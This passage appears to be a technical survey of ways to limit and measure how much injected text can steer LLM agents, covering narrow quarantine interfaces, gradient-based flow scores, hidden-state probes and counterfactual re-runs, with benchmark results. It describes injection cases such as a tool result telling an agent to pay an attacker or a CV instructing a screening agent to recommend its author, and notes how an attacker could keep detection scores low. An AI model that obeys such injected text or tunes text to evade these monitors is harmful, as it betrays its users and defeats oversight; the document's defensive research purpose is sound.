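There is a version of min-entropy leakage for random programs that also makes sense for integrity. Suppose someone draws a target output at random from M possibilities and tells the attacker, who then picks the document most likely to produce it. The attacker succeeds with probability

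(1/M) × Σ over y of max over u of P(y | t, u).

An attacker with no influence would succeed with probability 1/M, so the base-2 logarithm of the sum is the number of times influence doubles the chance of success. Secrecy researchers call this logarithm min-capacity, the greatest min-entropy leakage over all distributions of secrets. If the program is deterministic, the sum is N, the number of feasible values.

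Channel capacity and min-capacity are both close to zero for an attack that rarely works, even if the attacker can repeat it. Suppose an attacker instructs an agent to pay Mallory, and the agent obeys in about 1 of 100 attempts and otherwise pays Alice. The channel capacity is about 0.005 bits and the min-capacity about 0.014 bits, but an attacker who sends the instruction 100 times can expect about one payment.

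An adversary may also want more than the best chance at a single guess. Smith compares the program that publishes the secret only when it is a multiple of 8 with one that always publishes all but the secret's last 3 bits. Both have a min-entropy leakage of about 29 bits. With eight guesses, an adversary is certain to find the secret in the second case but has only about a 1 in 8 chance in the first. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, however, the first program may be more dangerous, because the adversary can tell when it has revealed the secret and guess only then.

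Gain functions allow for such differences. Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, present them as a way to measure how well a system protects a secret. A gain function g(w, x) gives the adversary's payoff from taking action w when the secret is x. The action might be a guess, a set of eight guesses or a decision to do nothing. Without seeing the output, the adversary's best expected payoff is

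max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x).

After seeing the output it is

Σ over y of max over w of Σ p(x, y) g(w, x).

Leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a guesser's best expected payoff after seeing the output to their best expected payoff before seeing it. When the payoff is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, this equals min-entropy leakage.

If payoffs are never negative, min-capacity is an upper bound on this leakage, whatever the adversary's goal. Each output y contributes at most max_x P(y | x) times the payoff the adversary could expect without seeing the output. Min-capacity is the logarithm of the sum of these factors over all outputs. Each factor is at most 1, so a program with two possible outputs can at most double the payoff an adversary expects from a secret.

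Nothing similar holds for integrity. The natural adaptation replaces the gain function with a harm function h(y), which scores outputs instead of guesses, and takes the worst expected harm an attacker can cause:

max over u of Σ P(y | t, u) h(y).

If the agent never pays Mallory without an attack, the expected harm starts at 0. One bit of influence can raise it to the full amount of the transfer, which is not a multiple of 0. Calculating the harm requires knowing h(y), and anyone who knows h(y) can do it without the bits.

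### Passing untrusted text through a narrow interface

A solver can't list everything a language model might write, but a developer can limit influence by restricting what the model may return. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans the task and calls the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. If the quarantined model can reply to the planner only by choosing from N answers, it passes on at most log₂ N bits. This limit holds for every document and every model, because processing the answer can't add information about the document.

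| What reaches the planner | Possible values | Capacity at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| a choice among eight options | 8 | 3 |
| a ten-digit account number | 10¹⁰ | 33 |
| 100 tokens of free text, vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 1,661 |

The last figure is an upper bound that no real document is likely to approach. Researchers have tried to use a model's internal gradients to get closer estimates for free text.

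The count has to include everything that gets through. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies the same reasoning to tool calls. If a checkpoint reduces each call to one of D declared capabilities or a refusal, it passes at most log₂(D + 1) bits per call, or about 3.5 bits for ten capabilities. But this bound covers only which capability the call uses. A call that sends data over the network also contains an address and the data, which can hold far more than 3.5 bits.

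In FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues that keeps untrusted results in variables, the planner sends a question to the quarantined model and specifies the answer's type. Constrained decoding enforces that type by blocking any token that would break the required format. FIDES then labels the answer with its type as well as its source. The types are ordered by how much information they can hold, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then lists of options, then free text. A policy can therefore allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would block untrusted text.

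In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting invitation and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner first gets a yes-or-no answer about whether there is an invitation. If there is, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes this variable to the calendar tool without reading it. The emails have 1 bit of influence over whether the agent creates an event, but much more over what the event contains, since the sender can choose its title, time and guests.

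In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, alone or in short combinations. They argue that none of these can express an instruction, which is different from arguing that they carry few bits. A whole number of up to 500 digits has as many possible values as 100 tokens of free text, so its safety depends on the planner not reading a number as a command. Jacob and colleagues do limit the length of lists, to stop an attacker from encoding text in them.

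They built three agents on this principle, and the capacity of the interface varies widely between them. The first shops online and judges products by their reviews. For each review, the quarantined model returns two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. That makes 121 combinations, or about 7 bits. The planner uses only the median of each score and the number of reviews, which further limits a single reviewer's influence. If four honest reviews have support scores of 4, 6, 9 and 10, a fifth can only make the median 6, 7, 8 or 9, which is 2 bits. If the honest scores are 7, 8, 8 and 9, the median is 8 whatever the fifth score is.

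The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's replies into a list of time slots. The week has 63 one-hour slots, so a single slot carries about 6 bits, while a list that can include any combination of slots carries 63 bits. The description of the meeting goes into the calendar as a variable that the planner never reads.

The third agent fixes software bugs. The quarantined model reads a bug report and outputs one of 52 bug categories, one of three difficulty levels, and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region consists of a file number, one of eight roles, and a first and last line. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, a region carries about 32 bits, so five regions plus the category and difficulty level carry about 167 bits. Separate models that have not read the report then propose repairs, and a quarantined judge returns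 the number of the best one.

### What the restriction costs

The three agents were tested with and without the restricted interface:

| Agent | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks succeeding, unrestricted | Attacks succeeding, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

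The restriction did not measurably reduce performance in the first two cases because a few scores or time slots contain nearly everything the task needs. A bug report often explains the problem in ways that a list of line numbers cannot, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the third agent's performance loss to this.

The attacks used one fixed text for each agent, telling it to leave the product page, send out calendar data or create an extra file. None tried to exploit the interface, for example by persuading the quarantined model to name the wrong lines of code. Jacob and colleagues state that their method does not prevent such deception, which they treat as distinct from prompt injection. The zeros therefore support the claim that instructions can't get through, but they don't measure how much harm an attacker could do by manipulating the answers the interface allows.

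Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. When it did not enforce any policy, an ordinary agent running GPT-4o suffered 152 successful attacks by their count. With policy checks, neither that agent nor FIDES suffered any. The checks reduced the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
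|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers much of the loss, except in the travel setting, where many tools are allowed to act on untrusted data and GPT-4o's trouble with variables limits it. The loss in banking is large partly because 44 per cent of the tasks require the agent to decide what to do based on what it reads, compared with 5 per cent in the workspace setting. Some of these banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside, which the policy is meant to block.

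However, these results don't show how much performance an agent loses when an answer is limited to 1 bit. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so their figures measure the loss from hiding text in variables and checking labels. The results from the shopping, scheduling and bug-fixing agents are better evidence about restricted answers.

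*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, a successor built on top of FIDES. It tells the planner which policies apply, so that the planner can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that browse websites, no attack on PRUDENTIA succeeded, while between 15 and 61 per cent succeeded against the ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. The user tasks in WASP are to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never needs to read the untrusted text.

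PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, after which the planner reads all of it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But endorsement also removes the limit on capacity for that email, so security then depends on the user noticing any job an attacker has added to the list.

Other designs fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *SPA* (2026) combines this approach with information-flow control in agents that persist from one query to the next. In *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents that run on small models, the planner commits in advance to every call that changes something. A second component may fill a gap in a call by choosing from a set of candidate identifiers, or it may answer "none" or "ask". With six candidates there are eight possible answers, so the choice carries 3 bits. Untrusted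 text can stop the sequence early but can't add or reorder calls. A sequence of three calls can stop at four points, which adds at most 2 bits. The body of a message is still free text and has no such limit.

### What a limit in bits proves

If the planner learns about untrusted text only through an interface with N possible values, it can behave in at most N ways for a given request, because documents that produce the same value have the same effect. This limit holds even against an attacker who knows the system and has spent months tuning the text, so it is a much stronger guarantee than a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks.

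The guarantee covers only the routes that someone has counted. A variable can carry any amount of text past a planner that never reads it, as in the calendar example. Each further question in a long task also adds to the total number of bits. The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for FIDES is narrower than a limit on capacity. It prevents secrets from leaking through direct data flows, but an observer could still infer something about them from the agent's choice of tools.

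Even a complete count of the N remaining outcomes doesn't show which outcomes they are. If a tool result can persuade the agent to pay any amount from $100.00 to $110.00, it has about 10 bits of influence and can cost the user at most $10. If it can only switch the payee from Alice to Mallory, it has 1 bit of influence and can cost the user the whole payment. Looking up Alice's real account number takes 33 bits and does no harm. A threshold between 10 and 26 bits would have separated attacks from normal traffic on the network servers, but here it would allow the theft and the inflated payment and block the harmless lookup.

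Restricting the agent to approved values is safer, but an approved value can still be used harmfully. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo's banking tasks, in which a bill tells the agent to pay the attacker as well. A rule that allows payments only to the user's known billers stops this, but it doesn't stop an injection that makes the agent pay one of those billers a second time. With eight billers on the list, the user loses money even though the choice of payee carries only 3 bits and every payee is legitimate.

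## Can influence be read from inside a language model?

A narrow interface limits influence whatever the text contains, but it suits only tasks where the developer can list the possible answers in advance. An agent that summarises contracts, for example, has to read free text. But if its developer has the model's weights, a program can calculate how the output would respond to a small change in any part of the input. Štorek and colleagues convert this response into bits with a measure called Geometric Information Flow (GIF).

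### Adding noise to a piece of text

A language model replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The model's layers turn the embeddings into a hidden state, another list of numbers, at the position where the next token will go. A matrix W then converts the hidden state into the token scores that determine the probabilities, p.

A word can't change by a tiny amount, but its embedding can. GIF takes a span of text, such as one sentence of a CV, and adds random noise Z to its embeddings while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. Each number in Z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ. The model then draws the next token, Y, from the disturbed probabilities. The flow from the span to the token is the mutual information

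I(Z; Y) = H(average distribution) − average H(disturbed distribution),

where the averages run over all values of the noise. If the noise has no effect on the probabilities, the two terms are equal and the flow is 0. If the noise keeps switching the model between different confident answers, each disturbed distribution has low entropy but their average has high entropy, so the flow is large.

Nobody can average a large model's output over all possible noise, so GIF uses an approximation that holds when the noise is small. Let u be one particular disturbance.

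1. The hidden state moves by about Ju, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the hidden state with respect to the span's embeddings.
2. The token scores therefore move by about WJu.
3. The matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ determines how much this changes the probabilities. The relative entropy between the disturbed and original distributions is about ½ uᵀMu, where

M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

(This is in natural units. Dividing by 0.69 gives bits.)

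GIF then replaces the model with a simpler channel, which multiplies Z by a matrix and adds normally distributed noise of its own. Štorek and colleagues choose the matrix so that a disturbance u shifts the channel's output distribution by exactly ½ uᵀMu. The mutual information of such a channel has a known formula:

½ log₂ det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M, which give the output's sensitivity in a set of perpendicular directions. This is the GIF score.

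Štorek and colleagues call the score a capacity, but unlike the channel capacity defined earlier, it is not maximized over ways of choosing the input. It instead assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction, which does not match the text an attacker would write.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) had already used the matrix M to explain predictions, taking its main direction to rank tokens by how much they matter to a prediction. The paper tested several such rankings by zeroing out the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and measuring how far the probability of the correct next token fell. Its rankings beat the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though often narrowly. Slopes at the original text therefore help predict what happens when tokens are removed.

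The approximation is accurate for small disturbances. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked it in 99 tests on 11 models, disturbing the hidden layers instead of the embeddings. The ratio of the actual change to the predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

### What the proof guarantees

Štorek and colleagues prove that the true flow satisfies

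I(Z; Y) ≤ ½ log₂ det(I + τM) + o(τ),

where o(τ) stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ approaches 0. They call this local soundness. The proof needs one assumption, that within some distance of the original embeddings the hidden state departs from the straight-line prediction Ju by at most a constant times the squared length of u.

The argument first replaces the average distribution, which nobody can compute, with the original distribution p. This can only increase the result. It then averages ½ uᵀMu over the noise, which gives (τ/2) tr M, where tr M (the trace) is the sum of M's eigenvalues. Finally, it shows that this expression exceeds the GIF score by at most an amount proportional to τ².

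Štorek and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check confirms that the bound follows from the assumption, but it doesn't establish how far from the original text the assumption holds in any real model, or how small τ must be for the error to be negligible.

### Estimating the trace

Computing M outright takes one backward pass through the model for every number in the hidden state. That is 2,880 passes per output token analysed for GPT-OSS 120B and 5,376 for Gemma 4 31B. The trace takes much less computation to estimate, and for small τ it gives nearly the same answer as the full formula.

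To estimate tr M, the program draws a random vector z with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. It passes z forward through the model's slopes, applies W and F, and passes the result back, which gives Mz without constructing M. The average of zᵀMz over many draws approaches tr M because the terms that mix different entries of z average to zero.

Štorek and colleagues use a refinement of this method, Hutch++. Its standard guarantee is that 2 + 4/(ε√δ) such products keep the relative error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, 181 products would keep the error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The Lean proof assumes this guarantee.

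Far fewer products are enough to rank tokens in roughly the right order. On 150 output tokens from AgentDojo tool calls, the rank correlation with the exact ordering was 0.957 at the setting that used the least compute and 0.988 at the one that used the most. The scores themselves, in bits, were less reliable than the order, with an overall error of 63 per cent at the first setting and 36 per cent at the second.

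### A CV that recommends its own author

In an example from Štorek and colleagues, a company's agent screens job applicants using a system prompt that requires five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript experience, but the CV contains an injected instruction to recommend the candidate regardless, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF assigns the injected text 82 bits of flow into the recommendation, the system prompt 27 bits and the remaining text 16 bits.

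The injection scores higher than the hiring criteria, as one would hope. The 82 bits are an estimate of how much someone could learn about random noise in the injected sentence from the output, so they don't mean that the applicant could have chosen among 2⁸² recommendations. A different τ would change all three figures. A channel-capacity calculation would instead count the recommendations and salaries that an applicant could obtain by rewriting the CV.

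### Attention as an alternative

An approach that needs less computation uses attention weights, which determine how much information each position in a layer takes from the positions before it. *RTBAS* (2025), a defence for agents that call tools, uses them to decide whether an output depends on a given piece of text. A small open model processes the conversation, and the defence records the sum, the average and several percentiles of the attention each piece receives. A small neural network then labels each piece as relevant or irrelevant. After training on data from 40 AgentDojo test cases, it classified 81 per cent of held-out examples correctly.

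*RTBAS* does not depend on the classifier for security, for which an 81 per cent success rate would be poor. If the classifier marks no untrusted text as relevant, the defence hides all of it before the agent makes its next call. If the classifier marks some as relevant, the call counts as untrusted, and the user must confirm it when the policy requires. A mistake can therefore hide information the agent needed or interrupt the user unnecessarily, but it doesn't let untrusted text pass as trusted.

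Attention is less convincing as a measure of influence, because information that one layer collects may not affect the final output. Štorek and colleagues describe an agent that turned a user's private notes into a public comment. The home address in the notes never appeared in the comment, but attention in the last layer still assigned it 9 per cent of the influence, while GIF assigned it none.

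### How well the rankings identify successful attacks

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on runs of six open models in three benchmarks: AgentDojo; MSB, which covers attacks on agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol; and AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents leak private information. Raw scores from different methods are not comparable, so they used only each method's ranking of the input tokens. For each tool call, they took the top k tokens and calculated the share that belonged to the injection or, in AgentDAM, to the private information. A run's score was the largest share in any of its calls.

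The table shows how well these scores separate successful attacks and leaks from other runs. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with a successful attack or leak scores higher than a randomly chosen run without one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking method | AgentDojo, top 5 | AgentDojo, top 50 | MSB, top 5 | MSB, top 50 | AgentDAM, top 5 | AgentDAM, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
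| GIF | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| slope of the chosen token's score | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| attention, following *RTBAS* | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

GIF clearly beats attention on average, although attention did better on AgentDojo for one of the six models. A simpler slope-based method that looks only at the score of the token the model chose does almost as well as GIF. Most of the advantage therefore comes from using slopes, and the matrix F and the information theory behind it add little to detection here. When asked to pick out the influential tokens, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.73 with the top 5 tokens and 0.87 with the top 50. GIF reached 0.80 and 0.91 on the same sample, at about a ninth of the cost.

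The abstract describes GIF's recall, the share of violations it catches, as near-perfect. The AUROC figures are more modest, and they come from a favourable test, because the scoring uses labels for which tokens belong to the injection, and a deployed agent doesn't have those labels.

An endorsement check can take their place, and one is needed anyway because a strong flow may be harmless. In the version that Štorek and colleagues tested, GIF selects the one, two or three spans with the greatest influence on each proposed call. A language model reads those spans with the user's task and allows or denies the call. Its detection scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times those of the same model reading the whole run. Qwen 3 8B, the smallest judge, improved most, by 9 to 12 per cent on F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. With one span per call, the check also used 63 to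 73 per cent fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB. The reduction was only about a fifth on AgentDAM, whose agent keeps little conversation history.

GIF can also detect a partly successful prompt injection that AgentDojo misses. In one AgentDojo run, an attacker used an injection to instruct the agent to forward the body of an email to the attacker's address. The agent wrote to that address but sent details of a calendar event instead. AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure because the agent did not send the requested text. GIF attributed 31 per cent of the flow into the recipient's address to the injection, while attention attributed the address mainly to neutral text. In the input that Štorek and colleagues print, the address appears only in the injection. The attacker therefore fully determined the recipient, so the 31 per cent does not measure the attacker's share of control.

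### When a different model does the measuring

GIF needs a model's weights, which companies often keep private. Štorek and colleagues therefore computed the scores with Qwen 3 0.6B, a small open model, on runs from much larger models. Replacing the original model this way changed F1 by at most 0.7 percentage points, even for GPT-OSS 120B, which is 200 times larger than the Qwen model and belongs to a different family.

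This result makes GIF much more practical, but it weakens the connection between the experiments and the theorem. The bound applies to the model whose slopes the program computes, which here is Qwen 3 0.6B, not the model that made the tool calls. The result may hold because models of different sizes use text in similar ways, or because the scores mainly detect features that would help any language model predict the call, such as an email address that appears in both the injection and the call. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

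### When an attacker rewrites the text

The theorem covers only small disturbances, but an attacker can make larger ones, and a small slope at the original text does not rule out a large change further away. For example, an honest banking result might have a low GIF score because small changes to its embeddings don't change the payment, even though a different result would make the model send the money to Mallory.

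This is especially likely when the model is nearly certain. If it is choosing between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, F contributes a factor of p(1 − p) to every sensitivity. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Suppose an injection is so effective that the agent pays Mallory with probability 0.999. Small changes to the injection's wording would make no difference, so the score would be low even though the attacker controls the payment.

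A simple model with two possible payees shows what happens to the bits. In this model, the log-odds of paying Mallory, ln(p/(1 − p)), respond exactly linearly to the noise, as the theorem assumes.

| Probability of paying Mallory | Typical shift in log-odds | GIF score (bits) | True flow (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.000007 | 0.000007 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.35 | 0.81 |
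| 0.999 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

With small noise, the score is correct but 250 times lower for the confident agent than for the undecided one. With large noise, which can reverse even the confident agent's choice about a quarter of the time, the true flows are similar for both agents. The score then overstates the undecided agent's flow, putting it above the 1 bit possible with two payees, and understates the confident agent's flow almost tenfold. These results are consistent with the theorem, whose error term is negligible only for small τ. But a low score doesn't guarantee that an attacker lacks control.

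Štorek and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but their tests avoid part of it by ranking spans. When the model is choosing between two tokens, the factor p(1 − p) multiplies every span's score equally, so it doesn't change which span comes first. Ranking by the slope of the chosen token's score, which does not contain the factor, gave similar results. The factor matters more for a fixed threshold in bits, or for a total over several output tokens. For example, once the model has copied the first digits of Mallory's account number, it may give each remaining digit a probability near 1, so the remaining digits would add little to the total.

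A related problem arises when tracing a model's answers to its training data, where the usual slopes contain a factor of 1 − p. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this factor by taking the slope of the log-odds instead. In one example, this raised the rank of the document that had taught the model a fact from 582nd out of 1,000 to first. GIF could use log-odds too, but the result would no longer be a local estimate of mutual information.

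Repetition can also hide influence. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where two positions carry the same information and each receives half the attention. Lowering the attention score of either one shifts weight to the other, so the output hardly changes. Lowering both scores would change the output, but a linear approximation misses this because it only adds the slopes for the two scores, and both are close to zero. If an attacker states an instruction twice, GIF may therefore miss the part of the instruction's influence that depends on where the model directs its attention, though it can still detect the part that comes from the information at those positions.

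An attacker who knows about GIF could exploit these weaknesses by searching for text that makes the model more certain or repeats the instruction. Štorek and colleagues did not test GIF against attackers who tune their text to keep the score low.

### Detecting an injection in the hidden state

A hidden-state probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the input from the numbers in a hidden state, without using slopes. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They labelled each example by what the agent had read, regardless of whether it then obeyed the injection.

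Dong and colleagues built probes that compute a weighted sum of the hidden state just before the model begins its reply. They trained the probes on AgentDojo runs and tested them on runs with new tasks, attacks and system prompts. On eight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979, while probes with random weights averaged between 0.46 and 0.59.

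The probes also detected injections that succeeded. In one test, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote injections and kept versions that took over the agent. Without retraining, the probes detected these with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. The hidden state therefore contained clear evidence of an injection just before the agent obeyed it. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap.

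A probe of this kind is useful for detecting injections. When Dong and colleagues used it to trigger a short passage of reasoning about the danger of injections, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded in 2.9 per cent of runs instead of 47.2 per cent. But the probe doesn't measure influence, because by construction it should respond as strongly to an injection that the agent reads and ignores as to one that the agent follows.

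### Swapping hidden states between runs

To find out whether information in a hidden state affects a language model's output, researchers change the state and let the model continue. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy the hidden state at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output changes.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares patching with probes. The probes predict whether the model has been told to carry out a command or to process it as data. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" might be a request or part of a note to summarise. Commands and data often differ in format, so a probe could learn to detect format instead of role. The strictest test therefore reversed the link between quotation marks and role found in the training data. The probes still reached an AUROC of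 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that used only length, position, punctuation and similar features scored 0.508.

The patching test used 100 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. For each pair, the test copied the hidden state from one request's run into the other's, but only along the direction that separates instructions from data. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this never changed the choice of tool at layers 8, 12 or 16, but it changed 82 per cent of choices at layer 18 and 98 per cent at layer 22. Copying everything except that direction changed only 4 to 7 per cent of choices at layers 18 and 22.

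The role was already readable in layers where patching it made no difference. One likely reason is that later layers can still get the original request from other positions and undo the change. A probe that works at layer 12 therefore doesn't show that the information at that position determines the next action. The effect at layer 18 shows that the model responds to an artificial change along this direction but, as Yu, Xing and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how the model uses the direction in normal operation.

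The same caution applies to real attacks. In 240 AgentDojo runs in the Slack setting, reducing the hidden state's value along the instruction-versus-data direction left the attack success rate near its original 34.6 per cent. Reducing it along a different direction, estimated by comparing attacks the model obeyed with attacks it resisted, lowered the rate to 21.2 per cent. The position of the change also mattered. In another set of runs, a change just before the agent's action reduced the attack success rate from 84.4 to 31.3 per cent, while the same change at a random position left it at 83.3 per cent.

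Copying whole hidden states had a stronger effect. At layer 20, a state from an obeyed attack made the attack succeed in 65.4 per cent of runs that had resisted it. A state from a resisted attack reduced success to 15.2 per cent in runs that had obeyed. Random changes produced success rates of about 6 per cent in the resisted runs, so the contents of the copied state clearly affected the outcome. But a whole state contains everything the model has gathered from the prompt at that point, including the user's request, so the swap doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the untrusted text. Removing that text and running the agent again tests its contribution more directly.

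## What do re-runs without the untrusted text show?

The direct way to find out what a piece of text did to an agent is to take it away and run the agent again. This is counterfactual attribution. Suppose the agent read document u and took action y, and let u′ be whatever takes the document's place in the second run. The influence of u on y is then the change in the action's log-probability:

Δ = log₂ P(y | t, u) − log₂ P(y | t, u′).

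If an injection raises the probability of paying Mallory from 0.01 to 0.95, its influence on that payment is log₂ 95, or about 6.6 bits.

The contamination of a single run, log₂ P(y | t, u) − log₂ P(y | t), has almost the same form as counterfactual attribution. It compares the document with the average of all the documents that might have arrived, so it depends on how often attacks occur. Counterfactual attribution compares the document with one chosen substitute, so it doesn't require guessing how often attacks occur, but the result depends on the substitute.

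### The choice of substitute

Suppose an agent sends $100 after reading one of three tool results. The table shows whether each of four kinds of re-run should produce the same transfer if it works as intended.

| What the tool result contained | Result deleted | Result reworded so that it gives no orders | Honest result in its place | User's request deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's real account number | no | yes | yes | no |
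| an order to pay Mallory's account | no | no | no | yes |
| Mallory's number, listed as Alice's | no | yes | no | no |

Deleting the result doesn't distinguish the three cases, because the agent can't pay anyone without an account number. Rewording the result and deleting the request both single out the order to pay Mallory, but neither distinguishes the forged number from the real one. Both would also miss the false claim of a 2 per cent handling charge, because it is phrased as a fact and not as an order. Only replacing the result with an honest copy separates both attacks from the harmless lookup. Benchmark designers can run this test because they have honest copies of their documents, but a defender with an honest copy could use it directly and wouldn't need the test.

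Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### Comparing the request with the tool results

Honest tool results also affect what an agent does, so a high score doesn't by itself show that something is wrong. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, therefore compare each tool result with the user's request. Their defence acts only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or running a command. For that action y, it calculates the support from the request and from each tool result by leaving them out one at a time:

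support(x) = [log P(y | everything) − log P(y | everything except x)] / |y|,

where |y| is the action's length in tokens. A long tool call has more tokens whose probability can fall, and the division corrects for this. The defence flags every tool result for which

support(result) > support(request) − τ.

At the default, τ = 0, the method flags a result that supports the action more than the request does. Raising τ makes it flag more results. Both sides of the comparison are divided by the length of the same action, so the division matters only when τ is not zero.

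The test relies on a pattern that Kim and colleagues found in AgentDojo runs. Without an attack, the request usually provides most of the support for a privileged action. When an injection succeeds, the request's support drops sharply, and one tool result provides nearly all the support for the action.

After the defence flags a result, a second language model rewrites it to remove any instructions, taking into account the user's request and the tool the agent wanted to call. The defence also replaces the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder, because the agent may already have copied the attacker's demand into its plan. The agent then chooses again. Attacks succeeded in 0.29 per cent of runs on average with the placeholder and 1.75 per cent without it.

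The table compares AgentDojo results for CausalArmor, PromptArmor (a defence that cleans every tool result), and an agent with no defence. It gives the success rate of the most successful of three attack templates, and the running time relative to the undefended agent.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks succeeding, best template | Relative time, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
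| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 53.6% | 32.5% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 0.6% | 2.44 |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 0.6% | 1.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | none | 89.4% | 19.0% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 0% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 0.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | 92.8% | 8.9% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 0.3% | 1.78 |
| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 0.1% | 1.22 |

Cleaning everything stops the attacks about as well as measuring influence first, but the agent completes fewer tasks and runs more slowly. Even with influence measured first, the two stronger models completed 6 to 7 percentage points fewer tasks than they did without a defence.

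Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product database as it goes. CausalArmor reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9 to 3.7 per cent. Task completion without an attack fell from 73.6 to 71.0 per cent.

They also prove a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds during a run of n steps with m possible harmful actions:

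n · m · e^−(β + γ).

Here β is how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the suspicious text is gone, and γ is how much more the cleaned text favours the right action than a harmful one, both in natural log units. With 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is 0.2 per cent. But the proof assumes that β and γ are positive at every step, in effect that the agent is competent and the cleaning worked. The formula doesn't include the measured support, so the bound doesn't cover how often the test misses an injection. It also doesn't cover false alarms on documents that contain no injection.

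### Removing the request instead

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the tool results in its re-run and instead replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If an injection has taken over the agent, the agent should do much the same thing in both runs. MELON stops the agent if a tool call in the real run closely resembles one from the re-run.

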